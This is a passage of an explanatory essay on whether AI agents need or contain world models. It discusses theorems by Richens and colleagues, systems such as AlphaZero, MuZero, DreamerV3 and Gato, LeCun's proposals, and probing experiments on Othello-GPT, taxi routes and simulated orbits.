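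The oddity also shows how much the proofs depend on the choice of goals. In an environment like this, a robot that moves at random will eventually reach any given room. It is therefore certain to succeed at "visit the kitchen, then the hall, then the study", or even at a list of a thousand rooms, though it has no model at all. Success at long goals is not enough to show that an agent has a model. The tester learns about the environment by making the agent choose between alternatives that depend on the immediate result of an action. Those goals are close to bets on the transition probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that bets well on all of them must encode those probabilities.

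A defender of the theorem can reply that practical tasks often involve such bets. The maintenance robot must decide whether to attempt the repair or fetch an engineer, and the better choice depends on how likely the repair is to succeed. Deadlines also rule out aimless wandering in most real work. This is fair, but it leaves open how many of a system's tasks depend on exact probabilities rather than only on knowing which action is best.

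### New goals and new environments

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024 about agents that face changes in the environment instead of new goals. An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what influences what. Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

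Extending the barometer example shows why. Suppose the state of the environment consists of the air pressure and the position of the barometer's needle, each either high or low. They always agree, and each day there is a 30% chance that both are low. A transition model that gives these probabilities is sufficient for any goal the agent can pursue with its usual actions. But the probabilities would be the same whether the pressure moved the needle or the needle somehow moved the pressure.

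Now suppose somebody jams the needle at "low". If the pressure moves the needle, the chance of low pressure is still 30%, but if the needle moves the pressure, the pressure is certain to be low. An agent that has only the original probabilities cannot tell which prediction is right, while one with a causal model can. A transition model contains some causal information, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not show how different parts of the state affect one another at the same moment.

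The difference between Alice and Beth likewise appeared only when their town changed. The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in a fixed environment, such as new destinations in an unchanging town. The 2024 theorem is more relevant for anyone who associates general intelligence with coping in unfamiliar surroundings, though it applies only to agents that can already adapt to many changes. Both theorems allow for differences of degree, because an agent may cope with some changes or goals and not others.

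### How far the results reach

Cifuentes cites the 2025 paper as *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", because the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved that the agent uses this information to plan.

The information might be stored in a very awkward form, such as a lookup table. The experiment's environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For 50 attempts at each, a tester would ask about 100,000 questions, and a table could list the correct opening move for every one. An agent that looked up its opening move and then wandered at random would achieve these goals as often as any agent could. The tester could reconstruct an approximate transition model from its choices, although the agent never simulates anything. This is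 consistent with the theorem, under which the table is one way of encoding the model, but it means the theorem can't be used to tell a simulator from a sufficiently complete table.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses its model, for example by reading facts about the environment from a network's internal activity. Unlike such methods, the theorem applies even to an agent whose internals are secret, as long as the agent meets its conditions. But applying it can miss knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model and a faulty planner may fail at so many goals that its choices reveal very little.

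Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that training one must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. This is right for agents that meet their conditions, in the sense that such agents must get the information about their environment from somewhere. But it doesn't imply that engineers must build a separate simulator, since training by trial and error may put the same information into an agent's policy without anyone planning it. Brooks could also still be right that robots can do without an *explicit* representation.

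"General" also has a special meaning in these theorems. It refers to the variety of goals an agent can achieve within one environment, which might have only 20 states. An agent that could arrange a few chess pieces in any requested order would be general in this sense, even if it could do nothing else. Deep Blue, which had an exact simulation of chess, might not be, because its programmers gave it one goal and no way to accept others. The theorem implies that an agent with this competence has a world model, but not that an agent without it lacks one. It therefore cannot show that general systems have a component that narrow systems are missing.

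The proof also works on one transition at a time. If the robot vacuum answers all the questions about the rug well, the tester learns how likely the vacuum is to get stuck there, but nothing about the kitchen door. If an agent is competent only at goals involving half the transitions in its environment, the proof guarantees a model of only that half. The accuracy of each part of the model depends on the length of the goals and how often the agent fails at them.

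## Systems built around an explicit simulator

Engineers build an explicit simulator into some AI systems but not others. If an explicit simulator made a system general, the systems that have one should be the general ones. For each system, it helps to know what its model covers, whether engineers supplied the model or the system learned it, and how many different tasks a single trained copy can do.

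### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the exact rules of each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017), as Deep Blue's programmers had done for chess. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each move it considers, recognise the end of a game, and score the result.

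AlphaZero has to learn which positions and moves are good. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses these figures to concentrate on promising lines. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of games. A better network improves the search, which provides better targets for training. Starting from random play, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

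Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Each copy has a perfect simulator of its own game and is as narrow as Deep Blue.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built this model from three functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. A *representation function* turns recent board positions or video frames into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and produces an immediate reward and a new hidden state. A *prediction function* takes any hidden state and produces a probability for each action and a *value*,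 which estimates all the reward still to come.

Suppose MuZero is playing a video game and can go left or right. The dynamics function predicts an immediate reward of 10 points for going left and none for going right. The prediction function gives the resulting states values of 50 and 70. MuZero discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so left is worth 10 + 0.997 × 50 = 59.9 and right is worth 0.997 × 70 = 69.8, which makes going right look better. MuZero then searches further ahead by applying the dynamics function to the new hidden states. It runs 50 simulations for each decision in Atari games and 800 in board games, most of them exploring promising actions.

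To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a recorded game and feed the next five real actions into the dynamics function, one after another. They adjust all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match how the game went, and the action probabilities match the search's choices. Training never requires the model to predict how the next board or screen will look. If the background colour has no effect on the score, the model doesn't need to represent it.

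MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. MuZero therefore worked in a wider range of games than AlphaZero, even though its model was less complete and AlphaZero had the exact rules. But each trained copy of MuZero still specializes in one game.

The learned model also had limits. In Go, it supported searches of up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training, but in Atari, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to errors in the model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model is most accurate at evaluating the way MuZero currently plays, and less accurate for its play at other stages of training. This weakness matters because a simulator is most useful for trying out things that a system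 does not already do.

An explicit model was not essential for playing Atari well, either. The best earlier program, R2D2, was model-free and had a median score of 1,921% of a human tester's, compared with MuZero's 2,041%. MuZero also played well when it chose the move its network rated highest, without looking ahead. By the end of training, the network seems to have learned much of what the search had found.

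### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 uses its simulator mainly for practice. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested it on more than 150 tasks, including controlling simulated robots, playing video games and navigating mazes. They used the same settings throughout, whereas engineers normally have to retune a learning algorithm for each new kind of task.

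DreamerV3 has three parts. The world model compresses each image into a short code and, given an action, predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A second network, the *actor*, chooses actions, and a third, the *critic*, estimates the reward to come. The actor and critic learn from imagined futures 16 steps long, with the critic's estimates covering rewards after that. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this way of using a model *background planning*.

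Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct what it sees. Hafner and colleagues showed the model five images of a maze and a full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 images. DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a series of easier lessons. A player has to make several tools before reaching a diamond, and rewards along the way are rare.

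Its breadth owes much to fairly humble adjustments. Rewards might be around 1 in one task and 1,000 in another, which can upset learning. DreamerV3 therefore predicts a compressed version of each number:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the same settings work for both. The adjustment helps the algorithm work in more domains, but it doesn't make the model cover more of the world. Hafner and colleagues still trained a separate model for each task and left a single model for many domains to future work.

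### Gato

Reed, Żołna and colleagues took the opposite approach in *A Generalist Agent* (2022) with Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Gato can play Atari games, hold a conversation, describe pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converts text, images, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of *tokens*, or small units of data, and learns to predict what comes next, as a language model does.

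Reed and colleagues trained Gato to predict only text and actions. They left images and other non-text observations out of the training target, so nothing directly taught the network what the screen would show after a button press. Gato has no explicit transition model and does no search, and it chooses each action by continuing the sequence.

Gato reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores zero. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. This is impressive for one network, but the programs that supplied its Atari training data played better. Gato learned its control tasks from recordings of specialist agents, each trained for a particular environment, and in tests it usually received a successful demonstration first. Its range therefore came largely from imitating other systems, and is weak evidence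 of how quickly it could learn a new task.

### A double dissociation

Neuropsychologists speak of a *double dissociation* when one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. It is evidence that neither ability depends entirely on the other. Explicit simulators and breadth show a similar pattern:

| System | What its explicit simulator covers | Supplied or learned | Range of one trained copy |
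|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The complete rules of one game | Supplied | One game |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and likely actions in one game | Learned | One game |
| DreamerV3 | Observations and rewards in one task | Learned | One task |
| Gato | No simulator | Neither | 604 tasks |

Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero has an excellent simulator but is narrow, while Gato is much broader even though it has no explicit simulator. In these four cases, the range of a trained copy corresponds more closely to the range of its training data than to the quality of its simulator.

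The dissociation concerns only *explicit* simulators. Gato may have learned something about how its environments behave without being explicitly trained to, and the theorems about capable agents give reason to expect this wherever it was competent at enough different goals. Gato is also mediocre at many of its tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether a system could be both broad and excellent without an explicit simulator.

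### Broader simulators since 2025

AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 each simulate one small world at a time, but more recent simulators cover far more. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it. It predicts video frame by frame in response to the user's controls, at 24 frames a second. According to DeepMind, its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and it can reproduce what a place looked like for about one minute after the user turns away. DeepMind also put SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in video games, into these worlds and had it walk to particular objects. This is a modest test, and a few minutes of consistency would be too short for most jobs.

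Genie 3 covers a much broader range of situations than the game rules AlphaZero uses, but it does not pursue goals. A person or another system has to decide what to do in the environments it generates. Even a very broad simulator therefore needs something to choose actions before it becomes a general agent.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, predicts a compressed description of a scene rather than the image itself. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of a robot's actions. To move an object, the system compares the predicted results of various actions with an image of the goal and takes the best action. Meta reported that robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects successfully 65–80% of the time. Because the system replans after every action, its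 predictions need to be accurate only for a short time, but longer tasks require intermediate goal images.

Dreamer 4 (2025), by Hafner and two colleagues, learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing. Its agent then practised only inside this model. When tested in the real game, it obtained diamonds, a task that can take more than 20,000 actions, in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Practice in a simulator can therefore carry over to a very long task, but not reliably. Dreamer 4 also covers only Minecraft, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned from videos of many kinds of scenes.

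Developers have since begun to combine prediction and action in *world-action models*. Zhu describes one of these, DreamZero, which predicts future observations and a robot's actions together. Its developers designed it to react quickly and list reasoning over long periods as future work. The newer simulators therefore cover much more than earlier ones, but long horizons remain difficult.

### LeCun's case for a separate component

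Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent advocate of the view that language models lack a necessary part. In his proposed design for autonomous AI, a world model fills in missing information about the present and predicts the results of an imagined series of actions. Other modules use these predictions to choose actions. *World Models* summarises the case that language models work mainly with text, which is a limited record of a continuous physical world, that they keep no lasting representation of that world's state, and that they are weak at reasoning about causes and making long plans.

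LeCun also objects to predicting every detail of what a camera will see. When a self-driving car passes a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and driving doesn't require it. LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), on which V-JEPA 2 is based, therefore predicts an abstract description of the scene, which can omit the leaves but include a pedestrian.

Abstraction allows a network to give every scene the same description, so that it could predict the next description perfectly without learning anything. Zhu calls this *representation collapse* and mentions a recent system, LeWorldModel, that avoids it by forcing the descriptions to spread out in a fixed pattern. The model must discard useless detail without discarding everything, and what is useless depends on the task, since the leaves would matter to somebody measuring the wind.

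LeCun left Meta in November 2025, arguing that the leading companies' focus on language models would lead to a dead end. The following month he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. AMI Labs intends to build systems that represent the physical world, remember over long periods and plan complex tasks. It wants to develop them with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that documents medical consultations. AMI Labs does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years, so its programme is not yet evidence for either side.

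The case is strongest for robotics, where a machine must predict physical details that people rarely write down. It is weaker as an account of generality, because language models became broad without the module that LeCun proposes. It also relies too heavily on what developers designed as evidence of what a network contains. A network trained to predict text may learn to keep track of the world, but need not.

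### Prediction and action in one network

Zhu explains how one network could learn to predict and to act without a separate simulator. Let h be what has happened so far, g the task, a the next action and o′ the next observation. The probability of an action and an observation occurring together can be split up in two ways:

p(o′, a | h, g) = p(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g)

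In the first version, p(a | h, g) is a policy and p(o′ | h, a, g) is a model of the action's outcome. The second version predicts what will happen next, then works out which action would lead to it.

Suppose a robot vacuum has reached the edge of a rug 100 times. It drove onto the rug 80 times and got stuck in 24 of those cases. It turned away the other 20 times and never got stuck. These counts give a policy (drive on 80% of the time) and a transition model (driving on leads to getting stuck 30% of the time). One can also use them to infer the action from the outcome. Of the 76 times the robot stayed free, it had driven onto the rug in 56, or 74%. A network that has learned all the counts has also learned these relations, even if its designers never built an explicit simulator.

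A language model could do the same with text. If its training data alternates between describing events and describing how people responded, predicting the next word sometimes means predicting an action and sometimes its result. Zhu also cites Fast-WAM, a robot-control system that learns to predict future images during training but can skip this step when it acts. It performs about as well as systems that generate the images every time. Learning to predict seems to have shaped the network's internal representations, which remain useful when no simulation is running. This makes it harder to classify systems by whether they have a simulator.

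The argument shows that one network can do both jobs, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models do both well. If the vacuum had driven onto the rug all 100 times, its records would contain nothing about turning away. Text has similar gaps, and Zhu warns that training on it does not guarantee good predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods. LeCun could accept the equation and still argue that video and robot data, or a different training method, would fill these gaps much better.

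### A trained agent against prompted language models

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, tried to compare the two approaches directly. They invented a game called FLUX, in which two players take turns doubling or halving one number in a row that starts as 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Halving rounds down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

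A language model turned the game's written rules into a program that simulates the game. Alaswad and colleagues used the program to train an agent over 30,000 games, then had the agent play 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the rules and the current board as text. The agent won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the other 10% to invalid moves. They suggest that predicting text may not be enough for tracking a changing situation and planning ahead.

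The comparison is not a fair test of that idea, mainly because the agent had 30,000 games of practice and the language models had none. The agent also learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that builds a table of how good each move is in each position. The simulator provided the practice games, but once the table is finished, the agent can look up its moves without the simulator. The experiment therefore measures the effect of practice at least as much as the effect of having a world model.

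The language models hardly needed to remember the state of the game, either, since they saw the board before every move. Alaswad and colleagues report that the models overlooked how close the total was to 20 and chose numbers that no longer existed. A player who can see the board can avoid both mistakes by adding and counting.

In games without language models, the trained Shrinker won 89.5% of its games against an Amplifier that moved at random, but lost every game to one that followed a simple rule and looked only one move ahead. For example, such a rule might succeed when the row is 2, 12, 2 and it is the Shrinker's turn. The Amplifier is about to double the 12 and win, so the Shrinker has to halve it. The Amplifier doubles the 6 back to 12, and they repeat this until move 15, when three numbers remain and the Amplifier wins.

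As the Amplifier, the language models won between 10% and 16% of their games, hardly better than random play and far worse than the simple rule. Playing well did not require a deep simulation of the future, though. All three models first appeared in 2024 or January 2025, so the result is a poor guide to models from late 2026.

Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative case study and do not claim it proves a general limit on language models. A fairer test would let a language model practise for thousands of games, or let it write its own simulator and use that to search for good moves. The second option is realistic, since a language model wrote the simulator in this experiment. Starting with six numbers instead of five would also be informative, because the agent's table would have no entry for the opening position, while a language model could still read the rules and choose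 a move, though perhaps not a good one.

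## Experiments on small networks trained on games, routes and orbits

It is hard to check what a large language model has learned about the real world, because nobody can write down all of the world's rules. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial worlds whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game, a street map or a planet orbiting a sun, and compare what the networks learn with those rules. Because these networks are narrow, the experiments also test whether a narrow system can acquire a world model that nobody built into it.

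### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

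They then used *probes* to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their best probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong roughly a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

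A simpler *linear* probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. The more complex probe might therefore have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The player to move changes every turn, so a disc that stays black is alternately "mine" and "yours". A weighted sum can't report the disc's colour because that requires combining ownership with whose turn it is.

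Some of this accuracy is easy to get, since guesses based only on where each player has moved are often right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with summaries of the moves that never simulate a change of colour, and found that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours". Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, retrained the network and scored linear probes on a scale from 0, for always guessing the most common content of each square, to 1. Probes scored 0.79 on the raw move list and 0.975 on the network. The finding also holds for other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported that all learned the layout of the board.

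A successful probe shows that the network's activations encode the board, but not that the network uses this information. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations partway through a computation until the probe read a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted every missing or extra move as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Such boards did not appear in training, so the network can't have been recalling what usually followed them.

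So Othello-GPT contains a state representation and uses it. Something in the network must also update this representation as discs change colour, but the edits do not show what.

### A bag of heuristics

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of the network, in which it first updates the board and then uses the board to find the legal moves. Othello-GPT cannot update the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network's eight layers allow only eight steps of computation in a row.

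Researchers who examined individual neurons in 2024 found many separate rules, each confined to a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. It also works only on those squares, so the same situation one row down needs a different rule. The network seemed to find legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if it completes a line of trapped discs, and an 8 × 8 board has 1,036 possible such lines. Neurons in three of the layers, singly or in groups, detected about three quarters of these lines almost without error.

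The researchers could not rule out that the network also contained a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was a "bag of heuristics". Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that such a collection falls short of a compact model of the game. A programmer needs only one rule, which checks the eight directions from a square for a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. The same rule works on a 10 × 10 board, while a collection with an entry for each line would grow from 1,036 entries to 2,256.

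The bag of heuristics is compatible with an internal board, though. The heuristics explain how the network works out the board, and the edits show that its predictions depend on that board. In their 2025 paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues allow for such mixtures, in which a world model explains only part of a network's behaviour.

Other networks trained on games may do more than combine local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They found that its network represents good future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This process is closer to simulation than anything in Othello-GPT, although Leela plays only chess.

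### Routes through Manhattan

Checking whether a model predicts legal moves is a weak test of whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

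They devised two stronger tests and tried them on networks that give driving directions. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are going to the same address. Any series of turns possible for one is then possible for the other. The *sequence-compression* test gives a network the two histories, samples 30 complete continuations after one of them, and checks whether the network also accepts those continuations after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%, and it fails the test if it rejects even one. The *sequence-distinction* test uses taxis in different situations, where some series of turns are possible for one taxi but not the other, and measures how many of these differences the network reproduces.

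Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and took start and end points from real taxi rides there. They trained some networks on the shortest routes between these points, some on the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. Each route in the training data consisted only of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions.

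| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
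| Valid trips, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To create detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. They closed no streets, although Quanta Magazine described the test that way. The network only had to reach its destination from a corner off its usual route. For the network trained on shortest routes, trips in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If the test trips were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would have left about 68% of them with no detour. The network completed 69%, so most trips with even one detour seem to have failed.

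The network trained on random routes did far better, more likely because of its training data than its size. Random routes lead through corners and combinations of turns that an efficient driver never tries. The network had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 89 million for the one trained on shortest routes, but the network trained on traffic routes also had 1.5 billion and was the most fragile of the three.

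The compression test is severe, so even this network looks rather incoherent, with a score of 0.50. If a continuation averages 40 turns, each comparison covers 1,200 turns, and about one disagreement in every 1,700 turns would make half the comparisons fail. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the same network scored 100%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that this network's directions implied. Starting from the real intersections, they traced 6,400 of its routes along real streets, adding a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that led in impossible directions and passed over other streets. About a fifth of the routes were invalid, but when they put random errors into the same proportion of correct routes, the map came out much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random slips. The same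 network nonetheless coped almost perfectly with detours at every tenth turn.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, and it finished at least 96% of its games legally however often they replaced its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction. It finished all its games legally without replacements, but only 5% when they replaced a tenth of its moves. It was trained on about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other version, so the amount of data may matter as much as the variety.

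This result complicates the case against heuristics. The version trained on random games passed coherence tests that the taxi networks failed, even though researchers found the bag of heuristics in that version.

### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

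F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides, which can't be predicted from Kepler's ellipses.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would arrive at Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

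The *inductive bias probe* is a method for finding out what lies behind a network's predictions. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. The method gives a trained network a little data about a new task and examines how the network extrapolates from it, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

Othello provides the simplest example. The researchers label every possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on a few labelled games, and have it predict the labels of other games. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to games that lead to different positions. A single agreement might be luck, so the researchers repeat this with many random labellings.

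A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 0 means uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore gave the network no advantage in learning other facts about the board.

Vafa and colleagues found that this was likely because the networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When they trained one type of network further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered only enough of the board to do its original task.

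These networks may not have been as good as Othello-GPT, since Vafa and colleagues report that about 90% of the networks' predictions were legal. Further training also measures how easily a network's knowledge can be adapted to a new use. A network might contain an accurate representation of the board that can't be adapted in a short period of training.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and the results were poor even in our own solar system. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems, it produced five different laws, one of which was

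F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

The cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1, so this formula describes a force that hardly varies. Two of the other formulas have the same range, and none of these three includes distance. The program was probably fitting formulas to predictions with little pattern in them, so the results don't show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity. The task may also have been partly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass, so the orbits contain little information about it. Even so, a network that relied on Newton's law should have predicted weaker forces at greater distances.

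### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force.

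Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly and sometimes sent the predicted orbit into the sun, but adding random noise to the training data made the predictions stable. The networks did not learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues also limited how far back the networks could look.

Newton's law needs only the last two positions. If Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

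r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM × r(t) / |r(t)|³ × Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, that moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

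A network given only two positions has to compute something like this last term. Linear probes recovered the force from such a network with an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 from a network given 100 positions. The result was reversed for the dimensions of the ellipse, which probes recovered with an R² of about 0.998 from the 100-position network and about 0.9 from the two-position network. Given enough positions, a network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and follows the curve, as Kepler did.

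The network that fitted ellipses also made the more accurate long-range predictions, because an estimate based on many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's model. The advantage should disappear if something, such as a passing star, disturbed the planet's orbit. A network that computes forces would need only two positions after the disturbance to predict the planet's motion, while one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old orbit with points from the new one.

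Liu and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent Newton's force, but part of the discovery depended on what they already knew. They chose two positions because they knew the form of the law, and they knew to look for forces and ellipses. Their simulated worlds were also simpler, with one sun of fixed mass and one interval between observations.

### What prediction requires

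Training a network to predict does not reward it for keeping a distinction that never affects its predictions. Brodjian and colleagues tested this idea by training the same kind of network on standard Othello and on three simpler variants. They then edited each network's internal representation of the board, as Li and colleagues had done, and scored the edits from −1, if the predictions still fitted the old board, to +1, if they fitted the edited one.

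| Version of the game | Linear probe score | Score for edits with that probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Discs may go next to any disc of one's own | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| The same, and discs never change colour | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, and discs never change colour | 1.000 | −0.95 |

Probes could recover the board in every version, but the edits worked reliably only in the standard game. In the last version, every game fills the board with the same chequered pattern, so the square alone determines a disc's colour. A separate representation of colour was therefore unnecessary, and editing colour had no useful effect. A different method, which overwrote all the activations at one layer, also worked in the second version (+0.66), so a failed edit does not prove that the network lacks a usable representation of the board.

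Brodjian and colleagues also built a simple world with two moving discs, shown to networks as a single row of pixels. Networks trained on it behaved as if they shifted the recent images along without computing where the discs were. The researchers then showed every new image from a different viewpoint and required the network to fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint. In one version of the world, this made edits to the discs' positions work much better, with two editing methods scoring +0.55 and +0.42, up from +0.21 and −0.07. The improvement disappeared if the network could access the earlier images after receiving the viewpoint.

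A network has to store more if it must store information before it receives the question, as in Wentworth's theorem. This helps explain why the Othello networks could manage while representing only part of the board. They can reread the entire list of moves at every turn, so they need to work out only what matters for the next move.

### How large a patchwork would have to be

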